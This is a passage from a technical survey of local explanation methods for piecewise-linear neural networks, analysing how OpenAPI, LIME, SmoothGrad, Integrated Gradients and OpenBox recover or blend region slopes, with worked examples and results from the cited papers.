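A single crossing is also harder to notice when there are many features. The d + 2 equations agree if a particular weighted sum of the readings is zero. In the two-feature draw, this sum is the third change in log-odds, plus 0.447 times the first, minus 0.737 times the second. With 786 readings, if we scale the weights so their squares add up to 1, a typical weight is 1/28, so a crossing sample's departure contributes about 1/28 of its size to the sum. The rounding errors of all 786 readings largely cancel, and together they contribute about as much as the error in one reading. A crossing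 can therefore go unnoticed if its departure is less than about 28 times the rounding error.

If the log-odds are accurate to 10⁻⁶, departures of up to about 0.00003 can go undetected. At h = 0.001, a departure of this size causes an error of roughly 0.002 in each weight, while rounding causes about 0.0014. So if the tolerance matches the rounding error, an undetected crossing usually causes about as much error as rounding does. The error can be larger when the crossing sample's weight in the sum is much smaller than the typical 1/28. About 8% of the time it is less than a tenth of that, and a departure ten times as large can then go undetected.

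The effects of several crossings can also cancel in the sum. But a ten-class model has nine rival classes, each with its own check, and the effects of samples that cross different boundaries are unlikely to cancel in all nine. The nine checks protect much less against a single crossing, because that sample has the same weight in all of them. If the weight is close to zero, all nine may pass.

### A tolerance that is too strict

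Making the tolerance as small as possible creates a different kind of false acceptance, in which no sample crosses a boundary.

Suppose the service in the running example rounds probabilities to four decimals and OpenAPI requires exact agreement. Even after all the samples are inside the region, rounding makes their equations disagree, so OpenAPI keeps halving r. By h = 0.00001 at the latest, as in the previous section, the service returns the same probability for every sample. All four equations then agree on D = (0, 0), and OpenAPI accepts it.

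Theorem 2 doesn't cover this case because the rounded output, unlike the network's log-odds, is constant in small patches and jumps between them. A sensible implementation would reject any draw whose readings differ by only a few rounding steps. It would then sometimes return no explanation, which is correct when every h small enough to avoid crossings is too small for the reported precision.

### What the service has to allow

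OpenAPI also requires a service that accepts arbitrary inputs. The accepted steps for the MNIST network are around 0.001 or smaller, but one grey level in an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so a customer who has to upload image files can't make changes that small. The service would need to accept pixel values as decimal numbers.

Clipping is another possible problem. Around a black pixel, half of the hypercube has negative values. If the service replaces these with 0 before running the network, the combined model has a boundary through the input for every black pixel that affects the output, so halving r never helps. The customer could avoid this by only brightening black pixels and only darkening white ones. This puts the input at a corner of the sampling box instead of the centre, which the equations allow.

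The method also needs the probabilities of all classes. If the service returns only the top few, the customer can still find D for each pair among them, but not the average D_c over all rivals. If the model isn't piecewise linear, the equations don't agree exactly at any h, so whether OpenAPI accepts an answer depends entirely on the tolerance.

### The returned r is not a safe radius

OpenAPI returns r along with the weights. Its check shows only that the samples it drew were in the input's region, although Cong and colleagues describe OpenAPI as finding a "proper hypercube", one that lies entirely inside that region. In the running example at h = 0.0625, a tenth of the square lies beyond x1 = 1, but three random samples all miss that part 73% of the time.

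More features mean more samples and a stricter test, but the test still depends on how much of the hypercube's volume lies outside the region. If 0.1% of a hypercube in 784 dimensions lies outside, OpenAPI accepts it nearly half the time. Random samples almost never come near the corners, where a deliberately chosen change to the image would end up, so the returned r could easily be 15 times too large, as estimated earlier.

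A customer who wants to know how far an explanation applies needs a separate method. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) queries the model to certify, with a probabilistic guarantee, a region around the input where a given explanation stays faithful. Piecewise-linear models are one of its special cases. A certified region can cross boundaries between linear pieces, as long as one linear explanation fits well enough across the whole region.

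### Later work

The experiments by Cong and colleagues still seem to be the main evidence on how well OpenAPI works, since most related research has gone in other directions. Xia Hu, one of the co-authors, returned to the problem in a doctoral thesis. Hu (2021) explains a black-box model by building a piecewise-linear model that imitates it, and also constructs piecewise-linear approximations for networks with curved activation functions. This approach covers more models but gives up exactness, which was OpenAPI's main advantage. Cong and colleagues had objected to imitation models because their explanations may not match the original model's behaviour.

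*BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) explains black-box regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. It looks for the largest neighbourhood in which a linear model works well, whereas OpenAPI shrinks the neighbourhood until the fit is perfect. Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek object that existing explanations tend to apply to very few data points. This is a reasonable objection to exact local slopes, since 10,000 test images can occupy 10,000 different regions. *BELLA* also avoids synthetic samples because they introduce uncertainty, although for OpenAPI the spare equation removes most of it.

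Cong and colleagues named recovering the hidden model itself (reverse engineering) as their next step. Cryptographers are also pursuing this goal, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) tackles it for ReLU networks that return only a label.

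## Do LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients fail in the same way?

OpenAPI discards any set of samples that appears to span two linear regions. SmoothGrad, LIME and Integrated Gradients instead combine information from several regions by design. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradient over many noisy copies of the input. LIME fits one linear model to the network's outputs on many perturbed copies. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a reference point, called the baseline, to the input.

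A sample that crosses into another linear region ruins the naive method's answer, but it moves the answers of LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients away from the local slope by only a limited amount. Repeating any of these three calculations gives nearly the same answer. However, the three methods evaluate the network at different points, so their answers depart from the local slope at different inputs.

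### More samples make the error steady

In the running example at h = 0.1, the naive method gave weights of (−1.11, 2.53) from one draw of three points and (−9, 42) from another. Suppose the customer instead draws thousands of points from the same square and fits a linear formula by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors.

Because the offsets of different features are independent, each fitted weight approaches the covariance between that feature and the log-odds, divided by the feature's variance. Integration by parts shows that this ratio equals a weighted average of the true slopes. For offsets t spread uniformly between −h and h, the slope at offset t is weighted in proportion to h² − t², so slopes near the input count most. The part of the square beyond x1 = 1 makes up 15.6% of the average. The fitted weight of x1 is therefore 1 − 4·0.156, or about 0.37, and that of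 x2 is 2.

Gaussian samples simplify the result, because the fitted weights approach the plain average of the gradient over the samples. With a standard deviation σ of 0.05, 15.9% of the samples pass x1 = 1, and the weight of x1 becomes 1 − 4·0.159 = 0.37 again. Other values of σ give:

| σ | Samples past x1 = 1 | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 15.9% | 0.37 | 2.00 |
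| 0.1 | 30.9% | −0.23 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 46.0% | −0.87 | 1.68 |

(In the last row, some samples also pass x1 = 0 or x2 = 0, where the first two units turn off.)

With enough samples, both weights stay within the range of slopes in the neighbourhood, which for x1 is −3 to 1. Their sign can still be wrong, as it is here once σ exceeds about 0.074. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the weight of x1 converges to 0.37, not the local slope of 1. It is typically within 0.06 of 0.37 with 1,000 samples and within 0.002 with a million.

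Rounding matters much less at these distances. Even if the API reports probabilities to four decimals, 1,000 samples at σ = 0.05 reduce the rounding error in each weight to below 0.001. But many samples this far from the input cross region boundaries.

Unlike the naive method, a least-squares fit leaves visible errors, commonly measured by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the fitted formula accounts for. At σ = 0.05, the weights (0.37, 2) have an R² of 0.86. The input's true formula has an R² of only 0.75 on the same samples, because it is exact on one side of the boundary and badly off on the other. So a high R² shows that a formula describes the neighbourhood well, but the average slope can have a higher R² than the local slope.

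The weights alone don't reveal any of this, because a network that was linear everywhere, with weights (0.37, 2), would get the same explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes more generally that one can deduce nothing tangible about a complex model from such an explanation unless one assumes that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

### When SmoothGrad and LIME agree

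SmoothGrad needs gradients, so it normally requires access to the parameters. A customer with only an API can get the same answer by least squares, as Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. They study a version of LIME for continuous features, C-LIME, which draws Gaussian samples around the input and fits an unpenalised linear model with equal weight on every sample. Their Theorem 1 states that with unlimited samples

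SmoothGrad = C-LIME = Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random sample, f is the function being explained and Σ is the covariance matrix of the samples. The C-LIME half is the standard least-squares solution. The SmoothGrad half is Stein's lemma, which says that for Gaussian samples cov(a, f(a)) equals Σ times the average gradient. It follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of a Gaussian density is the density itself multiplied by −(a − x)/σ², where x is the centre.

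The theorem holds for ReLU networks because they are continuous, but it can fail for functions with jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function, and their version of the lemma requires only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. Those conditions allow jumps, where integration by parts leaves an extra term that gradients don't capture. In the tree version of the running example, the log-odds jump up by 1 at x1 = 1. With σ = 0.05, SmoothGrad still gives x1 a weight of 0.37, but C-LIME gives about 5.20.

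SmoothGrad's weights also change gradually as the input moves. Between x1 = 0.99 and x1 = 1.01, the local slope drops from 1 to −3, while the SmoothGrad weight at σ = 0.05 goes only from −0.68 to −1.32. Agarwal and colleagues give M/(2σ) as the limit on how fast the weights can change, where M is the largest length of the gradient. This limit is too small by a factor of two, because their proof applies a bound on half the difference between two probability densities to the whole difference. The function |x|, which two ReLU units can compute, is a counterexample: M is 1, so the limit is 0.5/σ, but the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero. The correct limit, M/σ, still shrinks as σ grows, so wider sampling does give steadier explanations.

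Their experiments used small networks on one simulated and two real datasets, with up to 15 features. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same weights after about 100 samples, far fewer than the theory required. SmoothGrad's weights also stabilized with fewer samples than C-LIME's. The running example suggests why. With 100 samples at σ = 0.05, the weight of x1 typically varies by 0.15 between SmoothGrad runs and by 0.18 between C-LIME runs. SmoothGrad always gives x2 a weight of exactly 2 because the x2 entry of every sampled gradient is 2, while C-LIME's weight for x2 still varies by 0.08.

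These experiments are weak evidence about region boundaries, though. The networks used ELU units, which are curved for negative inputs, so they weren't piecewise linear. The main tests also set σ to 1 and rescaled the features of the real datasets to a standard deviation of 1, so the "neighbourhood" was about as wide as the data.

### Standard LIME switches features off

C-LIME is much closer to the naive method than LIME itself is. For images, the original LIME works as follows:

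1. Divide the image into patches of neighbouring pixels, or superpixels, and give each one an on/off feature.
2. Draw random combinations of on and off, and make an image for each by replacing the patches that are off, for example with a single colour.
3. Query the model on every image.
4. Weight each sample by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is now called the bandwidth.
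5. Fit a linear model to the weighted samples, usually with only a few nonzero weights.

Each weight describes the effect of removing a whole patch, so even the smallest perturbation is large. In the running example, we can treat each input as one patch and set it to 0 when it is off. At (0.95, 0.5), the log-odds are 1.95 with both on, 0.95 with only x1 on, 1 with only x2 on and 0 with both off. The weights (0.95, 1) fit all four exactly and equal the local slope multiplied by the input. A large perturbation doesn't always cross a boundary. Here, turning x1 off changes it by 0.95 but moves it away from the boundary at x1 = 1, so no sample crosses it.

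At (1.5, 0.5), switching x1 off crosses the boundary. The local slope there is (−3, 2), and multiplying it by the input gives (−4.5, 1). LIME's four log-odds are 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0, and the fitted weights are (−0.5, 1). These weights correctly describe the effect of setting x1 to zero, but they greatly understate how sensitive the output is to a small change in x1.

For tabular data, LIME uses a different kind of on/off feature, which *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses. LIME divides the range of each original feature into boxes, by default at the quartiles of a training set. The on/off feature is on if the sample's value falls in the same box as the input's, and off otherwise. The fitted weight therefore compares the average output inside the box with the average output outside it.

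LIME's feature weights have been derived exactly for a linear model, using Gaussian samples that count for less the farther they are from the input. Each feature weight is the model's true weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the bandwidth and the box containing the input. This factor can be zero. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its value at the input is 0.42, and the bandwidth is 0.5. By the formula, the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the box, so those above the box and those below it cancel. LIME then gives the feature a weight of zero, however strongly the output depends on it. Samples crossing into other linear regions can't cause this failure, because a linear model has only one region.

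### Shrinking LIME's bandwidth

If the readings are exact, the naive method eventually gives the right answer as the perturbation distance shrinks, but shrinking LIME's bandwidth doesn't have the same effect. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a dataset of wines. When they reduced the bandwidth from the default of 0.75 to 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. At 100, it ranked the features differently than at the default.

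LIME draws its samples before weighting them, so reducing the bandwidth leaves the samples where they are and puts almost all the weight on the input itself. With on/off features, the nearest possible other sample has one whole feature switched off. If that distance is 1 and the bandwidth is 0.1, the sample's weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4·10⁻⁴⁴. A constant then fits the weighted data as well as any other linear model.

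Tiny sample weights produce a constant fit only when combined with a penalty or rounding error. In exact arithmetic and without a penalty, least squares would still use the samples with one feature off, and each coefficient would equal the effect of removing that feature alone. But LIME uses ridge regression by default, and its penalty outweighs samples with such tiny weights, much as it did in the experiments by Cong and colleagues.

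Gaudel and colleagues' S-LIME instead draws samples at the scale of the bandwidth. For images, it fades each patch partly towards black, drawing the patch's remaining strength uniformly between 1 − σ and 1, and weights all samples equally. As σ goes to zero, the fitted weights approach the gradient with respect to these strengths. For a black baseline, this gradient is the local slope times the input, summed over each patch.

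This makes the bandwidth behave like a perturbation distance again. At (1.5, 0.5), any σ up to 1/3 keeps every sample at or above x1 = 1, and S-LIME gives x1 its exact weight of −4.5. At σ = 1, the samples extend down to x1 = 0, and the weight of x1 is about −0.06.

Choosing σ in advance is no easier than choosing h. On a ResNet trained to classify the brightness curves of stars, the bandwidth with the best R² was 0.0001 for one input, 0.003 for a second and 0.02 for a third. Averaged over the test inputs, R² on that network was 0.87 for S-LIME and 0.44 for LIME. For AlexNet on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the averages were 0.84 and 0.55. Each method's R² seems to come from its own samples. If so, these comparisons somewhat overstate S-LIME's advantage, because a linear formula fits a small neighbourhood more easily than a large one.

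On a decision tree or random forest that outputs a constant in each region, S-LIME with a small σ correctly gives a slope of zero, but the user learns nothing from it. S-LIME also can't handle text, because words can't be varied continuously.

### Integrated Gradients averages along a path

Integrated Gradients uses gradients along the straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the input, rather than sampling a neighbourhood. For each feature, it averages the gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature.

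Take the input (1.5, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0). The path crosses x1 = 1 two thirds of the way along, so the average slope of x1 is

(2/3)·1 + (1/3)·(−3) = −1/3

Multiplying by 1.5 gives x1 an attribution of −0.5. The slope with respect to x2 is 2 along the whole path, so its attribution is 2·0.5 = 1. The two attributions add up to 0.5, the difference in log-odds between the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness. Multiplying the local slope by the input doesn't guarantee it, and here gives (−4.5, 1), which adds up to −3.5.

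Integrated Gradients and LIME agree here because x1 and x2 contribute separately to the output. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds more generally that, for smooth models, LIME's weights resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. The resemblance can fail badly when a unit combines features. If the third unit has the diagonal boundary from earlier, with pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1.5, the log-odds at (1.5, 0.5) are still 0.5. Integrated Gradients now returns (0, 0.5), crediting only x2, while LIME, with equal weight on its four samples, returns (0.5, 0), crediting only x1. The local slope is (−3, −2), so a small increase in either feature would lower the output.

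LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree because they sample different points. Integrated Gradients uses a path that raises both features together, and the last quarter of that path lies beyond the boundary. Only one of LIME's four samples, the original input, lies beyond it.

### Computing the path exactly

Most implementations of Integrated Gradients estimate the average slope from a limited number of points. Too few points can give an attribution the wrong sign, even though the method is meant to average across regions. With five evenly spaced points on the path to (1.5, 0.5), starting at the baseline, the slope is 1 at four of them (counting the slope at the baseline as 1) and −3 at the other. The estimated attribution of x1 is then 0.3 instead of −0.5.

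Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show how to remove this error for a ReLU network with known parameters. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where the path enters a new linear piece:

1. Calculate each first-layer pre-activation at the two ends of the path. It changes linearly in between, so if it goes from q to r with opposite signs, the unit switches at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along.
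2. Sort these switching points, which divide the path into pieces.
3. Repeat the calculation for the next layer within each piece, and continue to the last layer.

In the running example, the third pre-activation rises from −1 to 0.5, so the unit switches on 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the way along the path. The gradient is constant on each side of the switch, so multiplying each piece's gradient by the change in the input across it, then adding the results, gives the exact attribution. This works for class scores and log-odds, but not for probabilities, whose gradient varies even within a region.

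A line crosses far fewer regions than the whole input space contains. With a fixed number of layers, the number of regions it crosses grows at most polynomially with the number of units per layer. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then measured the usual estimate on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, with a black baseline:

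| Network | Average pieces on the path | Error of the usual estimate | Samples for 5% error, usual rule | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The usual practice is to add samples until the attributions approximately satisfy completeness. The large errors in the third column show that this test is too weak. It checks only the sum of an image's thousands of attributions, so errors in individual features can cancel.

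The trapezoidal rule gives half weight to the two ends of the path, and it needed between 17% and 39% fewer samples on average. It isn't always better, because the gradient changes in jumps. For each network, Sotoudeh and Thakur found images on which it was less accurate than the simpler rules. The sample counts also leave out the hardest images, which needed more than 1,000 samples.

An attribution on the large network combines about 14,000 linear formulas, only one of which applies at the input itself. These formulas can differ a lot even over short distances. Between test images and slightly altered versions that the network misclassified, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

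### One framework for all three

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight explanation methods, including these three, as versions of one procedure called local function approximation. Each method finds the linear model with the smallest average error over a neighbourhood, using its chosen neighbourhood and measure of error. LIME fits the linear model to the network's outputs, whereas SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients fit it to the network's gradients. Because a linear model has a constant gradient, the best match to a varying gradient is its average.

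The difference between the neighbourhoods explains why the methods depart from the local slope at different inputs. These are the answers for the original running example, with LIME's samples weighted equally:

| Method | At (0.95, 0.5) | At (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Local slope | (1, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 0.05 | (0.37, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Local slope × input | (0.95, 1) | (−4.5, 1) |
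| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.95, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| LIME, features replaced with 0 | (0.95, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |

At (0.95, 0.5), the boundary is one standard deviation from the input, which affects SmoothGrad. It doesn't affect Integrated Gradients or LIME, because the input lies between the boundary and the baseline. At (1.5, 0.5), the boundary is ten standard deviations away, and SmoothGrad is exact. The boundary now lies between the input and the baseline, so Integrated Gradients and LIME both combine the slopes on its two sides.

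The three methods also don't all use the same units. Han and colleagues prove that on a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the model's weights, while LIME and Integrated Gradients return the weights multiplied by the input. They confirm this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy. The raw numbers from two methods can therefore differ even when both are correct.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and its best linear approximation. To do so, they find a point where the explanation has a large error and build a neighbourhood that contains it. That neighbourhood could be anywhere in the input space, so the theorem doesn't establish how quickly an explanation loses accuracy with distance from the input, which a user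 would want to know.

In their experiments on a neural network for the same life-expectancy data, they perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zero, and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise. Which method does best on such a test therefore depends largely on the choice of perturbation.

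Han and colleagues also point out that LIME implementations don't seem to hold back samples to check the fit, so they can overfit when samples are few, with the naive method being the extreme case.

### Recent work on LIME's samples

Newer variants of LIME mostly try to improve its fidelity, meaning how well the fitted model matches the original near the input, and its stability, meaning how little the explanation changes between runs. GLIME, for instance, builds the distance weights into the sampling distribution to avoid drawing thousands of samples and then ignoring most of them.

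Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ABLE* against sampling around the input, because the samples may all lie far from the decision boundary. ABLE adds noise to the input to create several starting points. From each one, it searches for a small change that flips the prediction, and then for another that flips it back. The two points in each resulting pair lie close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to these pairs.

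Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME, GLIME and two other variants on 18 combinations of six tabular datasets and three network architectures. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 combinations and ranked best for stability in 12, and they report ties in 4 cases. They ran four versions of ABLE with different search methods, which gave it more chances to come first.

ABLE's weights can describe a different linear region from the one containing the input. In the running example, the class changes where g = 0, and the point on that boundary nearest to (0.95, 0.5) is about (1.45, 0.17), on the other side of x1 = 1. If ABLE's searches find the smallest changes that flip the class, its weights should be roughly proportional to (−3, 2). These weights would describe the decision boundary correctly but give x1 the opposite sign from its local slope.

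Another approach keeps LIME's sampling but replaces the linear model. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a decision tree with softened splits, initialized from an ordinary tree and refined by gradient descent. They report higher fidelity than the usual surrogates on several tabular datasets. Unlike a linear model, a tree can place a split near a region boundary. But each leaf of their tree holds a constant, so the tree approximates a slope with a series of steps.

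Their quality measures reflect how far this work has moved from trying to recover the local slope. They score stability by the cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, which ignores the length of the weight vectors. The naive method's two bad draws, (−1.11, 2.53) and (−9, 42), have a similarity of 0.98, although one is about 16 times as long as the other. SmoothGrad with enough samples would have a similarity of almost exactly 1 while returning a slope of 0.37 where the local slope is 1.

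They also score regularity, the similarity between the explanations of neighbouring data points. For two inputs on either side of x1 = 1, the correct local slopes are (1, 2) and (−3, 2), which have a similarity of only 0.12. A method that recovers both slopes exactly would therefore score worse there than one that blends them.

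## Is the slope of a single region the right explanation?

Scoring blended slopes above exact ones is a flaw only if the user wants the exact slope. A customer with only an API can't easily separate the question of whether the exact slope is what they want from the difficulty of finding it. Someone who has the network's weights can compute the slope without samples, which avoids the problem of samples crossing boundaries, but they still have to decide whether the slope is a good explanation.

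### Reading the slope from the weights

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, by Chu and colleagues, presents a method called OpenBox. It multiplies out the weight matrices with the inactive units set to zero to get one linear formula for each class score. It also derives one inequality per hidden unit, and together these inequalities bound the region.

At (0.95, 0.5) in the running example, the first two units are on and the third is off. The two active units have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output layer multiplies these by 1 and 2, so the formula has weights (1, 2) and constant 0. The inequalities that define the region are x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 ≤ 1. For other piecewise-linear units, OpenBox multiplies by the slope of the active piece instead of by 0 or 1.

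The weights in each formula are the gradient of a class score. Standard software computes this gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output. For the network that Cong and colleagues explained, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, computing a single slope this way takes about 250,000 multiplications. One backward pass can also return the averaged slope D_c, because D_c is the gradient of one score minus the average of the others. OpenBox takes about 37 million multiplications because it carries all 784 inputs forward through every layer, but its intermediate results contain the gradient of every hidden unit, which the inequalities and the margin require. OpenAPI recovers the slope from outputs alone, which takes more than a thousand times as many operations as OpenBox.

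Chu and colleagues based their explanation on the weights of each class score, but the probabilities don't determine those weights. Cong and colleagues later used OpenBox to compute the differences between the classes' weights instead.

OpenBox can also describe a whole network as a list of regions with one formula each. It goes through the training data and adds an entry whenever an input's activation pattern isn't already in the list. Checking every possible pattern is infeasible because a network with 484 hidden units has more than 10^145 of them. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) gives a more efficient way to search for all the regions, including in networks where some connections bypass layers.

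### Small networks with few regions

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, using networks with only ten hidden units. Each network had 8,000 training images and 1,024 conceivable activation patterns. They also trained versions whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero:

| Task | Logistic regression, test accuracy | Network, test accuracy | Patterns | Constrained network, test accuracy | Patterns |
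|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot or bag | 99.7% | 99.9% | 78 | 99.9% | 3 |
| Coat or pullover | 83.9% | 86.8% | 23 | 86.7% | 18 |

On a sample of 600 test images per task, OpenBox's formulas reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's did not. Some of LIME's predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1.

The exact weights were not always easy to read. The heatmaps for boots and bags highlighted recognisable parts, such as the ankle and heel, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered, which Chu and colleagues describe as a trade-off for the network's higher accuracy. The constraints made the heatmaps much clearer with almost no loss of accuracy, and concentrated the weight on the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover.

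In the constrained coat-or-pullover network, a single region held more than 98% of the training images. One formula explained nearly every prediction, so the network was close to a linear classifier. These experiments are the best case for exact explanations. The same results should not be expected from a network with hundreds of hidden units, where every test image may lie in its own region.

### Tests that favour the exact slope

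The main advantage of using a single region's slope is that it comes from the linear formula the network applies to the input being explained. The same weights apply to every other input in the region. There is also no need to choose a neighbourhood, because the region's boundaries define one.

Cong and colleagues tried to show that these weights are also more useful. For 1,000 test images per dataset, they ranked the pixels by the absolute size of their weights and altered up to 200 of the 784, one at a time. They set pixels with positive weights to 0 and pixels with negative weights to 1, which should lower the confidence in the predicted class. OpenAPI's weights lowered it more than those of four rival methods in most comparisons, and also changed more labels. (The paper gives these results only as curves.)

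Changing a pixel to 0 or 1 usually moves the image far outside its linear region, because typical margins are a small fraction of the pixel range. This means the test doesn't really check whether the slope is exact within that region. If anything, the good result suggests that the slope at the input remains a fair guide well beyond it, which is more useful to know.

The comparison with the rivals is weaker, because the procedure handicaps them:

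- Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, so black pixels always get a weight of zero and come last in the ranking. Integrated Gradients does the same if the baseline is a black image. But MNIST images are mostly black, and brightening a black pixel with a negative slope can lower the confidence a lot.
- Saliency Maps, which came last, discards the signs of the slopes. The procedure therefore sets all its chosen pixels to 0, including those that ought to be brightened. Cong and colleagues themselves blame the missing signs.
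- LIME could use only the API, and fitted its weights to samples.

The baselines didn't include the obvious competitor, a plain gradient with its signs kept. The gradient of the log-odds would have tied with OpenAPI, since the two are equal. The gradient of the probability would have given a different ranking, because it weights each rival class by its probability, whereas D_c weights them all equally. If "pullover" has a probability of 9% and eight other rivals share 1%, "pullover" gets 90% of the weight in the probability gradient for "coat". This weighting may well give a better explanation of why the network chose "coat".

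In their second test, Cong and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each image's explanation and that of its nearest neighbour in the test set. OpenAPI's explanations had the highest similarity on every model and dataset. They attribute this to inputs in the same region having the same weights, but that can't be the whole reason if neighbouring images rarely share a region. Even in the ten-unit networks of Chu and colleagues, the similarity was exactly 1 for only about half of the images. In larger networks, a high similarity would mostly mean that different regions near the data have similar slopes.

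The similarity is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. A method that returned the same weights for every image would score a perfect 1. Because cosine similarity ignores vector length, the probability gradient of a two-class model would score the same as the log-odds gradient, even though its weights vary with the model's confidence. Sharing weights within a region is a more meaningful advantage for the trees, because many images could share a leaf. Cong and colleagues stopped splitting a node once it held fewer than 100 training images.

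### Slopes that are correct but unhelpful

An exact slope can still mislead someone who wants to know about larger changes. Take the running example, but weaken the third unit's effect from −4 to −1:

g = ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 − 1)

The output now rises with x1 until x1 = 1 and then stays level. At (1.5, 0.5), the log-odds are 2 and the exact slope is (0, 2). The first weight is zero because x1 has saturated: a little more or less of it makes no difference. But setting x1 to 0 would halve the log-odds, so an analyst who concluded that the prediction doesn't depend on x1 would be wrong. (This is different from the saturation of softmax probabilities, which taking log-odds removes.)

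Extra hidden units could make the output zigzag slightly as x1 changes, with a height of 0.002 from trough to peak and slopes of 5 and −5. Predictions would barely change, but the exact weight of x1 at (1.5, 0.5) would become either 5 or −5, and its sign would flip every 0.0004 along x1. If x1 were a pixel, changing it by one grey level would pass through about ten regions. Given precise enough outputs, OpenAPI could find the weight correctly, but the output would not change at that rate for any pixel change that an image file can represent.

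The two problems need different remedies, neither of which returns the slope at the input. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.05 averages the ripple away but still gives x1 a weight of about zero, because the surrounding trend is flat. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x1 an attribution of about 1, which matches the effect of removing it.

This problem is more serious in practice, and a crossing sample does more harm to the naive method, when the slopes of neighbouring regions differ more.

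### How different are neighbouring slopes?

Crossing a boundary sometimes leaves the slope unchanged, for example when a later layer is entirely off, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes. More often, it flips one unit and changes the slope by

(effect of the unit's output on the log-odds) × (gradient of the unit's pre-activation)

In the running example, this is −4 × (1, 0) = (−4, 0), which is larger than the original slope of (1, 2). But that network has only three units, and in a large network the slope is a sum of many such terms. If 50 units in the last hidden layer are on, and their contributions are equally long and point in unrelated directions, switching one off changes the slope by only about a seventh of its length.

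Kim and Kim (2018), in *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks*, studied which units cause the largest changes. They prove that, for random weights and layers whose widths grow at different rates, the largest change of slope eventually comes from the narrowest layer. They then followed straight lines between images of a 4 and a 9 through networks trained on MNIST, recording how much the slope of the log-odds along the line changed at each boundary. With 50 units in the last hidden layer, they found:

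| Hidden layer | Share of boundaries crossed | Average change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 46% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 16% | 4.7 |
| 4 (narrowest) | 7% | 10.9 |

Most crossings were therefore fairly mild, and a few were severe. Region Difference, the measure Cong and colleagues used, counts every crossing equally. Kim and Kim suggest ignoring the slope changes from the wider layers when the last layer is narrow enough. That suggestion is too strong for this network, where the fourth layer accounts for only about a quarter of the total change. The changes were also measured along one direction at a time, so they don't give the full distance between the two slope vectors.

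In three sample paths that Kim and Kim plot, the slope was steepest near the decision boundary. Three paths are very little evidence, but if this is typical, exact slopes are least representative of their surroundings for borderline predictions, which are the ones people most want explained.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) studied much larger image classifiers in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* They argue that counting regions is a poor way to judge how nonlinear a network is, because the network can compute almost the same function in neighbouring regions. They instead propose absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along a line and a straight interpolation between the outputs at its two ends. In the running example, the log-odds are 1.85 at both x1 = 0.85 and x1 = 1.05, with a peak of 2 in between, so the area is 0.015.

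They measured both quantities on 1,024 closed paths, each joining a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. The number of regions on a path barely predicted the path's deviation, with average rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27 across two architectures, two datasets and several levels of label noise.

Gamba and colleagues also trained increasingly wide versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. The number of regions kept growing with width, but the deviation peaked at the width where the network first fitted every training label, and then fell. They interpret this as neighbouring regions becoming more alike in very wide networks.

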